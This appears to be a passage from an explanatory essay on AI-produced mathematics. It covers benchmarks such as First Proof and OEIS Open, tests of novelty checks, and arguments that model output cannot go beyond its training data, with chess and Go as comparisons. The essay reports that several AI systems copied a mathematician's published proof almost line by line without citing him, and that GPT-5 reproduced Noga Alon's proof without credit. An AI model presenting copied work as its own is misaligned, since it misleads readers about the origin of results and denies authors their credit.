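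This defence doesn't cover unpublished work. Training data can include lecture notes, drafts on personal websites and conversations in which a mathematician tried out part of a proof on a chatbot. Experts generally would not know about these, and only the company could check for them. After OpenAI published a set of proofs in August 2026, some people claimed that some of the ideas came from unpublished work. Opening the training data would help in such a case but might not settle it, because, as Mossel himself notes, the same idea can appear in another language or formulation.

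In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) makes a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. Most public evidence about AI and mathematics comes from announcements of successes, which often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computing cost and the possible contamination of the problem by earlier literature. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these announcements, because that requires fixing a list of problems in advance and reporting the results on all of them.

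### First Proof

The First Proof project twice set problems that its contributors had solved but not published, both times in the first half of 2026. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions in *First Proof*. Most were lemmas, or intermediate results, from larger papers in progress, and each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The organisers had tried roughly twenty questions on models from Google and OpenAI and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer. For these tests they had switched off the setting that lets companies train on conversations, although Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty. They then posted their encrypted answers and gave the public about a week to attempt the questions.

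Many claimed solutions arrived, and nobody could grade them all. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that most of those he had looked at were bogus, though a few might be right. After expert feedback, OpenAI believed that at least five of its attempts were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). The Harvard Math Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much a mathematician had guided the model.

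The precautions against contamination also failed once. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, contributed a question without remembering that a partial proof was on his own website. Participants found a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Claims that a proof is unpublished therefore need checking, even when they come from its author.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that stores nothing. In April the organisers gave several models thirty minutes on each candidate problem and discarded two problems whose answers followed quickly from the literature. None of the models solved any of the ten that remained. The organisers then tested four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams.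 Each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.

The systems returned 39 solutions, and the organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that the referees would not know which system wrote each one. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal, and at least two reviewed each one. A solution passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. For two others, systems produced attempts that a person might repair with substantial work. No system made real progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system solved six or seven problems. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

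The referees also looked at where the arguments came from. On three problems, AI systems produced proofs that differed from the human ones, and the approach to one of these, in probability theory, impressed the referees. The theorem in Problem 2 was new to the record, but all three systems that proved it did so by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a similar problem. Several copied his phrasing almost line by line, along with his invented terms and even the letters he used as labels, without citing him. The organisers say that a human who submitted this would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

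The test had only ten problems, and the score of seven combines the best efforts of four systems. The April screening made the test harder, because it would have excluded any problem that a slightly weaker model solved within half an hour. The choice of problems also made it easier than research, because each one came with a guarantee that a proof of eight pages or less existed. Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians, and that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

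### OEIS Open and the harder Erdős problems

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on questions that nobody had solved. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a database in which mathematicians record sequences of whole numbers and note patterns that they cannot prove. The benchmark consists of 492 such conjectures written in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up answers online.

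With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%, and GPT-5.5 settled 26%. The models spent an average of $6 to $10 on each conjecture they settled. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system from Google, had earlier settled 44 of the same 492. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44%. The success rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, as expected of a search that can keep making new attempts.

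Adamczewski also gave some of the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and their scores did not improve. This is only limited evidence that the models weren't mostly finding old answers, which a library should have made easier. The papers date from 2022 or earlier, so the models had probably been trained on many of them, and papers that answer such obscure questions may not exist.

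The conjectures are obscure. The researchers who assembled the set asked Gemini to choose problems that were not famous and that suited automated proving. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for almost half, the OEIS entry for the underlying sequence lists no references. Some of the Lean statements may also misstate the conjecture, which tends to make them easier to settle. The results are very probably new theorems, but many may be ones that no person had seriously tried to prove.

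Models score far lower on harder problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 Erdős problems that Bloom picked as both significant and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, and the computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000. It refuted one conjecture, problem 74, in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. Most of the 63 problems it never settled had two to five attempts each.

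Both benchmarks report models' failures, which answers the complaint that announcements leave them out. They will become contaminated as people publish solutions and future models train on them. Epoch AI and Adamczewski both suggest excluding any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses bias in the choice of problems by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures.

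### Can a model judge what is new?

A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem has already been published. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists searching for earlier work and crediting sources as separate requirements for any research claim. That search took up much of the Aletheia team's time, which raises the question of whether a language model could do it.

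Several systems that generate research ideas automatically include a novelty check, which usually retrieves similar papers and asks a language model whether the idea is too close to them. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing checks. The researchers had a model rewrite each of 95 recent papers on artificial intelligence in four ways to look like a new proposal, which made 380 copies. They gave each check a proposal along with up to twenty papers, including the original, so the check should have rejected it. They then removed the original, so that the same proposal counted as new and the check should have accepted it. The checks should also have accepted a further 400 ideas, which a model had generated from earlier papers and which contained a contribution that researchers went on to publish.

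| Novelty check | Copies rejected, of 380 | Rejected after the original was removed | Later-published ideas rejected, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC (compares wording) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The retrieval filter caught every copy only because it rejected almost everything. ARC had no false alarms but missed most of the copies. CoI-Agent, an existing check, did well on both counts, as did ClaimNov, the researchers' own program. ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, compares each with the closest claims in earlier papers, and gives the full comparison to a language model for a verdict. When the researchers changed the rule to reject any proposal with even one unoriginal central claim, false alarms on the later-published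 ideas rose from 1.5% to 57%. Most good papers contain something old, so a check that demands novelty in every part will reject most of them.

The proposals were all about AI research, and the same model that wrote the disguises also acted as the judge. The test also gave each check a short list of papers, which included the original whenever there was one. For the Erdős problems, the hard part was finding the papers for such a list. One answer that Aletheia rediscovered was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved the problem.

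## The argument that output cannot go beyond the training data

Searching the literature can show that one particular result is old. Some people think there is no need to look, because a language model could not have produced anything new in the first place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A language model is a function of its training data.
2. It can therefore only combine or interpolate what the data contained.
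3. Combining or interpolating old things does not produce anything new.
4. So a language model creates nothing new.

If "new" means that no mathematician knew the result, the conclusion is almost certainly false. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures from the OEIS with no human help and no internet access, and it is very unlikely that people had already settled all of them. So either a premise is wrong or "new" means something stricter in this argument.

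### Where the argument comes from

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. By this she meant that people had to supply the method, though not the answer. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform.

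Alan Turing (1950) considered the objection that a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by his teachers, or the effect of following well-known principles. His question shows that a standard strict enough to exclude everything learned from others would exclude people's work too, though it proves nothing about machines.

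The other version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. He expected his critics to credit the surprise to his own creative act rather than to the machine. But he thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind sees every consequence of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who assumes this will see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences", the attitude behind the scandal of deduction.

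The best-known modern version comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. This is a claim about meaning, though people often quote it as one about novelty. *Stochastic Parrots* argues that a model trained only on text has no access to what the text is about and no intention to communicate, so readers supply the meaning themselves. Even if that is right, the text can still be new. A program that put words together at random would constantly write new sentences, though nearly all of them would be worthless. A proof assistant can pick out the correct proofs whether or not the author meant anything by them.

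Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gives a more recent version of the argument in *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*. She accepts that a model can go beyond what any single person knows, but objects that people wrote its training data. She contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a program that produces its own training data by playing games against itself, and imagines a future "AlphaMath" that would start from only the axioms and rules of set theory. She expects such a system to make genuine discoveries.

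### Training data that nobody wrote

A model's parameters depend on its training data, the developers' design choices and some random numbers. But a machine can follow fixed rules and still be impossible to predict in practice. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies what it would return for an untried number.

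The argument also depends on what counts as data. If the word covers only what people wrote, a reasoning model is shaped by more than its data. DeepSeek's model wrote about 5.3 million attempts of its own over its whole training run, and it was trained to favor the ones that worked.

Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. If each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts was marked simply right or wrong, the marks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is roughly the text of one novel. A large model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, so by this measure human writing still supplies almost all the information.

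But the measure leaves out the attempts. Each grade applies to an attempt, often thousands of tokens long, that the model produced from what it already knew, some random choices and a great deal of computation. Training stores part of the results of that computation in the parameters, so the model can then reach similar answers more often. Carbone describes a method called process supervision, which rewards correct intermediate steps, whereas DeepSeek gave no credit for them. Both methods reinforce text that the model itself wrote.

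A proof assistant can grade attempts to prove statements that nobody has proved before, so people don't have to supply the answers. With this kind of grading, Carbone's contrast between language models and AlphaZero becomes a matter of degree. One can still call the model a function of its data by counting all its own attempts as data, but then its output can stay within the data and still go beyond what people have written.

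### Interpolation in a hundred dimensions

Interpolation means estimating something between known cases, and extrapolation means estimating something beyond them. If you know a child's height at six and at eight, estimating it at seven is interpolation and estimating it at twelve is extrapolation. Critics often say language models can only interpolate, though Carbone says the models reach new ideas only "through extrapolation".

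Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined the idea with a geometric definition. Suppose that a list of d numbers describes each item in the data. For an image, these could be the brightness values of its pixels. Each item is then a point in a space of d dimensions. The *convex hull* of the data is the set of all weighted averages of those points:

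x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

Here x₁ to x_N are the data points, no weight λ is negative, and the weights add up to 1. If you hammer a nail into a board at each data point and stretch a rubber band around the nails, the hull is everything inside the band. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

A new point is outside the hull if it lies farther out than every data point in some direction. With one number per item, the only directions are larger and smaller, and a new item will usually fall within the range of the old ones. With a hundred numbers per item, a new item is outside the hull if any weighted sum of its numbers is larger than the same sum for every old item.

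Suppose data points are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. Balestriero and colleagues quote a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, under which a new point will almost certainly fall outside the convex hull of the existing ones if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points.

They also state that with more than 11 trillion points, a new one will almost certainly fall inside, but this is a mistake. The 1988 theorem concerns the chance that every point in the collection lies outside the hull of the others. Near the threshold, some of the trillions of points start to fall inside, while any particular point is still almost sure to be outside. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the chance for a single new point. When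 d is large and there are (d/2x)^(d/2) data points, its chance of falling inside is about e^(−x), which is one half when x is about 0.69. With d = 100, that means about 72^50, or roughly 10^93, data points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The number depends on how the data points are spread. For points that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, found a threshold near e^(d/2), or about 5 × 10^21 points for d = 100. That is still hundreds of millions of times 11 trillion, so the mistake makes Balestriero and colleagues' case look weaker than it is.

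They found the same pattern in real images. They used a neural network trained to recognise objects, which converts each picture into 512 numbers. They chose some of those numbers at random and counted how many of 100,000 test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with ten numbers, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. They conclude that today's models are nearly always extrapolating and that this does not stop them from performing well.

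However, the hull is probably not what critics have in mind when they say "interpolate". If all the data points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the others, because a straight line between two points on a circle cuts across the inside. Yet if the new point sits between two close neighbours, most people would say that estimating its properties from theirs is interpolation. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), a reply to Balestriero and colleagues, makes a similar argument. Images have a great many pixels but often lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, and a new image may well lie between known ones on that surface. Balestriero and colleagues had already found that new points fell outside the hull even when artificial data followed a one-dimensional path, but this doesn't show that the hull is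 the right thing to measure.

It is less clear that language has such a surface. Carbone reports a 2025 study of the points that represent tokens inside language models. Some points had many close neighbours while others next to them had far fewer, which should not happen on a smooth surface. The irregular points corresponded to words with several meanings.

In any of these senses, a result's position relative to the training data is a poor guide to whether it is a discovery. A page of random letters is worthless even though it may be far from anything in the data. The number 193,707,721 lies between 2 and 2^67 − 1, so it is an interpolation on the number line, but Cole didn't find it by averaging other numbers.

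A more useful definition for mathematics might be that a result is an interpolation if someone who knew the neighbouring published work could derive it by routine steps. Some of the models' results fit this definition, including the Erdős solution by Aletheia that followed immediately from published theorems. GPT-5's idea of adding a single outsider to the set in problem 848 fits less well. Under this definition, someone has to examine a model's results to tell whether it only interpolates, because its design isn't enough to show this.

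### Every proof is a combination

A model's proof arranges familiar symbols, rules and theorems in a new order, and so does a person's. Euler refuted Fermat's claim about primes by showing that 641 divides 2^32 + 1. A well-known short proof of this needs only remainders:

- 641 = 5 × 2^7 + 1. So 5 × 2^7 leaves a remainder of −1 when divided by 641, and its fourth power, 5^4 × 2^28, leaves a remainder of 1.
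- 641 = 5^4 + 2^4. So 5^4 leaves the same remainder as −2^4.
- Replacing 5^4 by −2^4 turns 5^4 × 2^28 into −2^32. So −2^32 leaves a remainder of 1, which means that 641 divides 2^32 + 1.

A student who has learned about remainders knows all the facts needed, but probably wouldn't think of writing 641 in those two ways. Turing remarked that the rules of a logical system permit a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both reason soundly. If the rules allow 50 steps at each stage, there are 50^20, or about 10^34, ways to take twenty steps, and very few of them lead to an interesting result.

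Every proof in Lean's Mathlib library combines the same few kinds of step. If such combinations could never be new, nobody could prove a new theorem in Lean.

Critics need a narrower sense of "combine" if their argument is to exclude machines but not people. They might mean copying with small changes. That fits the AI solutions to First Proof's Problem 2, which followed Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar result almost line by line. But on three other problems in the same test, AI systems found proofs that differed from the human ones.

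Or they might mean building from known methods without adding a new kind of object. By that standard most published mathematics is combination too, so the objection would apply to human mathematicians as well. It would matter if models could never form new concepts, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Critics might also say that models combine ideas haphazardly, whereas people do it with a purpose. This was a reasonable description of a program that only continued text, but it doesn't explain how a system finds a correct twenty-step proof among 10^34 possibilities. Haphazard choices would almost never produce one.

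### Can a program output more information than it contains?

Another version of the argument uses information theory. A program, it says, cannot output more information than it and its input contain. Stated carefully, this is a theorem. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of characters s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. If a program p turns an input x into an output y, then

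K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + a small correction

because one way to print y is to run p on x. If a language model makes no random choices, its output can't be much more complex than its parameters, the software around it and the prompt put together.

This limit does not stop the model from finding a hard proof, because even a very long proof can have low complexity. A short program, given only the theorem's statement, can try every possible string until it reaches a valid proof. The proof it prints therefore has a complexity only slightly greater than that of the statement, even if the proof is millions of lines long. Such a program is far too slow to use, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Mathematicians need a faster way to find the proof, and the theorem about complexity does not limit how fast a program can be.

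Picking tokens at random weakens the limit further, because it adds information that was in neither the program nor the prompt. Random text is useless by itself, but a checker can keep the rare candidate that is a proof.

A related theorem does limit what a model can learn about the physical world. The data-processing inequality states that no calculation on a set of measurements can increase the information they carry about the thing measured. Without an observation, a model can't work out the mass of a newly discovered planet from old textbooks, however long it reasons. Theorems are different because they follow from axioms already in the training data. Calculation from those axioms can't settle some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, but that is equally true for people.

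### What new results owe to old ones

A result can be new and still depend heavily on earlier writing. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) argues that mathematicians should treat a novel idea from a language model as "a source of communal pride". He builds on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to older ways of handling information, such as markets. A price sums up a lot of economic detail that buyers and sellers never need to know. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model similarly lets people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of such a model mainly as an intelligent agent.

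Guillen wrote most of the essay in August 2026. He opens by asking what it would mean if a model's output settled the Riemann hypothesis or the famous question of whether a smooth fluid flow can become infinitely violent in a finite time. In September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge had found such a breakdown in an idealised frictionless fluid pushed by an outside force. A day later OpenAI announced a similar result, from an internal model, for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Buckmaster gave considerable credit for his construction to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which Guillen took as support for his view. The credit is good evidence that the result drew on human ideas, but a person working without AI would have needed those ideas too.

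Goldberg, who works on combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she did not believe AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July 2026. Since then, she writes, a single prompt has been enough to solve some difficult problems, including ones she had tried and failed to solve. She thinks a key ingredient is that the models have taken in all past work in mathematics, which no person could do.

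That breadth does help, as when GPT-5 connected Erdős problem 515 with a theorem about subharmonic functions. But Goldberg also predicts that AI will dominate mathematics for about twenty years while it finishes a "mop up", and that people will then have to supply the key ideas for further progress. She doesn't believe that AI can supply them now or ever will. Her conclusion doesn't follow from models having learned from people, since mathematicians learned from people too. She gives no separate argument for it.

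Relying on earlier work also raises a practical problem about credit. Buckmaster could name the people whose ideas he had used, but GPT-5 produced a proof identical to Noga Alon's without mentioning him. Anyone who publishes a model's proof therefore has to trace its sources, and the model may not be able to identify them.

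## What search adds in chess and Go

AlphaZero, the program that Lisa Carbone contrasts with language models, taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Board games are good for studying what search contributes, because what people put into a program is fairly easy to separate from what it works out during a game.

### Looking ahead

A chess program looks ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and works back from those scores to evaluate the current position. Suppose it has three possible moves and its opponent has two replies to each. A score of +1 means the program is better off by about one pawn.

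| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| C | −9 | +5 | −9 |

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worse for the program, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. The program plays A, even though the best position in the table comes after C. When it looks further ahead, it repeats this at every level, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Programmers call this method minimax.

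The program doesn't need to score every position. It has already calculated that A is worth +0.5 when it finds that one reply to B leads to −1. B can't be worth more than −1, so the program can skip the other reply. It rules out C in the same way, and gets the right answer after scoring four of the six positions.

A program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, but *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts a chess game at about 80 moves with 35 choices at each, or roughly 10^123 sequences. A chess program therefore looks only a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. In a conventional program, this function is a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move and how safe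 the king is.

Search makes even a crude evaluation function much stronger. Without being taught about sacrifices, a program that only counts pieces can give up a rook because its search finds that it will win the queen three moves later.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue looked up some of its moves. Grandmasters had compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and endgame tables gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces. A third store, the "extended book", summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that had done well in them. The bonus influenced the search but didn't dictate the move.

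People also wrote the evaluation function, which had about 8,000 features. A missing feature could cause problems. For example, when each side has one bishop left and the bishops move on squares of different colours, the game is often a draw even if one side is a pawn ahead. The hardware of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not detect this, so its engineers had to add a correction in software, which slowed the whole system down.

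The rest came from searching between 100 and 200 million positions a second. In the second game, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Deep Blue first built a positional advantage and then denied Kasparov any counterplay. Kasparov was so astonished that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly twenty years. People had written every feature in the evaluation function, but nobody had worked out those moves in advance. Lovelace made the same distinction between supplying a method and supplying the answer in 1843.

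Endgame tables combine search and retrieval. A computer builds a table by searching backwards from every possible checkmate. During a game, the program only retrieves the result.

### AlphaGo's two networks

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, with about 250 legal moves at each turn. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that programs had to learn the necessary knowledge, first from human games and later from games against themselves.

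AlphaGo, which DeepMind unveiled in January 2016, used two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and it learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The value network predicted the winner from a given position.

When the researchers first trained the value network on human games, it memorised the results of particular games. Its average error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on a single position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so what the network had learned carried over to new positions.

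The researchers also made a stronger policy network by letting a copy of the original play against earlier versions of itself. It beat the original in more than 80% of games, yet the full program played better when the original proposed the moves. The researchers attribute this to people considering a variety of promising moves, which a search needs, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one.

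### The selection rule

Before each move, AlphaGo runs many simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value that simulations have found after this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search.
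- n counts the simulations that have tried this move, and N counts those that have tried any move from the same position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the program estimates its value and updates Q for every move that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has visited most often.

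Suppose that c = 1 and that the network strongly favours one move, with a prior of 0.6 and a value that stays at 0.50. Another move has a prior of 0.01. The search has never tried it, so n is 0, and its value starts at 0. As long as every simulation goes to the favourite, the scores develop like this:

| Visits so far | Favourite: 0.50 + 0.6√N/(1 + N) | Outsider: 0 + 0.01√N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.559 | 0.100 |
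| 1,000 | 0.519 | 0.316 |
| 2,620 | 0.5117 | 0.5119 |

After about 2,600 visits, the outsider has the higher score and gets its first trial. If the position after that move is worth 0.8, the outsider's score jumps to about 1.06 and the simulations switch to it. If that value holds up, the outsider will overtake the favourite in visits after about 2,600 more, and the program will play it. If the position is worth −0.5, the search won't try the outsider again until about 40,000 visits.

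A low prior therefore delays a move's first trial without ruling it out, but the delay can be too long. In training, a later program, AlphaGo Zero, ran only 1,600 simulations per move, so it would never have tried this outsider. For this reason, its developers mixed random noise into the priors for moves from the current position, in a ratio of one part noise to three parts network. If the noise gave the outsider a probability of 0.1 and the favourite none, the outsider would first be tried after about 260 visits.

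The favourite's value matters even more, because the search tries unlikely moves sooner when the likely ones look worse. If that value were 0, meaning an even game, the search would try the outsider after only 60 visits, even without noise.

Even after search tries a move, it can override the prior only if the value network rates the resulting position as good. The network can't learn to do that from human games if people never play such moves.

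### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone that puzzled the commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, took about ten seconds to see how the move worked with the black stones already on the board. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match by four games to one.

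Google, which owned DeepMind, said that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move, an estimate that *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* attributes to AlphaGo itself. A program that imitated human players would therefore almost never have made the move. AlphaGo made it because its search and evaluation favoured it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of the program as merely a machine until he saw the move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

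The figure measures how unusual the move was, and most moves that unusual are bad. People also play such moves. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 led to his only win, and Google gave it the same 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which came out in 2017, learned from no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random parameters and gave it the rules. A single network proposed moves and estimated values. The training repeated three steps:

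1. The program plays games against itself, using search to choose every move.
2. Training adjusts the network's priors towards the moves that the search visited most, and its value estimates towards the actual winners.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The rules of Go decide who won each game, so a program can learn from its games without anyone supplying answers. Mathematics doesn't offer this advantage in the same form. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

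For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught program, with 54% right against 49%, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. Master also used some hand-written features, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of starting from human games.

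The search was still essential. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked first. In theory, that gap means about 200,000 wins for every loss. But the network alone nearly matched the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, which scored 3,144. The network was not trained on expert games, so its skill came from millions of earlier searches. Like an endgame table, it stores the results of search, but it can also apply them to positions that nobody has searched.

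AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Some chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory to play at full strength. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the more promising lines. DeepMind later adapted the method in AlphaTensor, which treats finding faster ways to multiply matrices as a game.

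Both programs rediscovered much of what people already knew. AlphaZero found the twelve most popular human chess openings, and AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use before settling on previously unknown variants. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside AlphaZero's network. It is hard to tell whether a language model has rediscovered an idea or recalled it from its training data. These programs trained without human games, so their results show that self-play can both reach existing human knowledge and go beyond it.

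### What professional players learned

The rules of chess and Go determine the result of every position under perfect play, just as axioms determine their theorems, but somebody still has to find the good moves. If chess and Go programs produce knowledge that people can use, people's own play should have changed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Using a Go program stronger than any person and 58 billion simulated game patterns, they compared the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have played. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the human decision. They found that professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman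 programs arrived. The professionals also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

*Computers and chess masters*, a paper on elite chess players, describes two other studies of Go that make it likely the programs were the cause, which timing alone doesn't prove. In one, the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in under two years, with younger players gaining considerably more. The other study compared Korean professionals who had access to such a program with players in the Korean Army, who had no access. The army players showed no significant improvement.

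Because an AI program does the grading, a player who memorises openings it rates highly will score well without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the programs' solutions and keep using them. Some of the "novel" moves may therefore have been new only to human play. The improvement is still real, since the graders are far stronger than any person. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating at no more than 3,900. But the data on moves can't show how much of the gain came from understanding.

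### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess concepts found only in AlphaZero. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help solve a task. AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, using as few of the numbers as possible.

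They then kept only the concepts that helped another AI program choose better moves and contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. For each one, they collected positions that showed it clearly and turned them into puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated above 2,700, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

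| Grandmaster | Right before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Right afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four improved, from a combined 13 right answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some of them. This is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero, but only weak evidence of how much.

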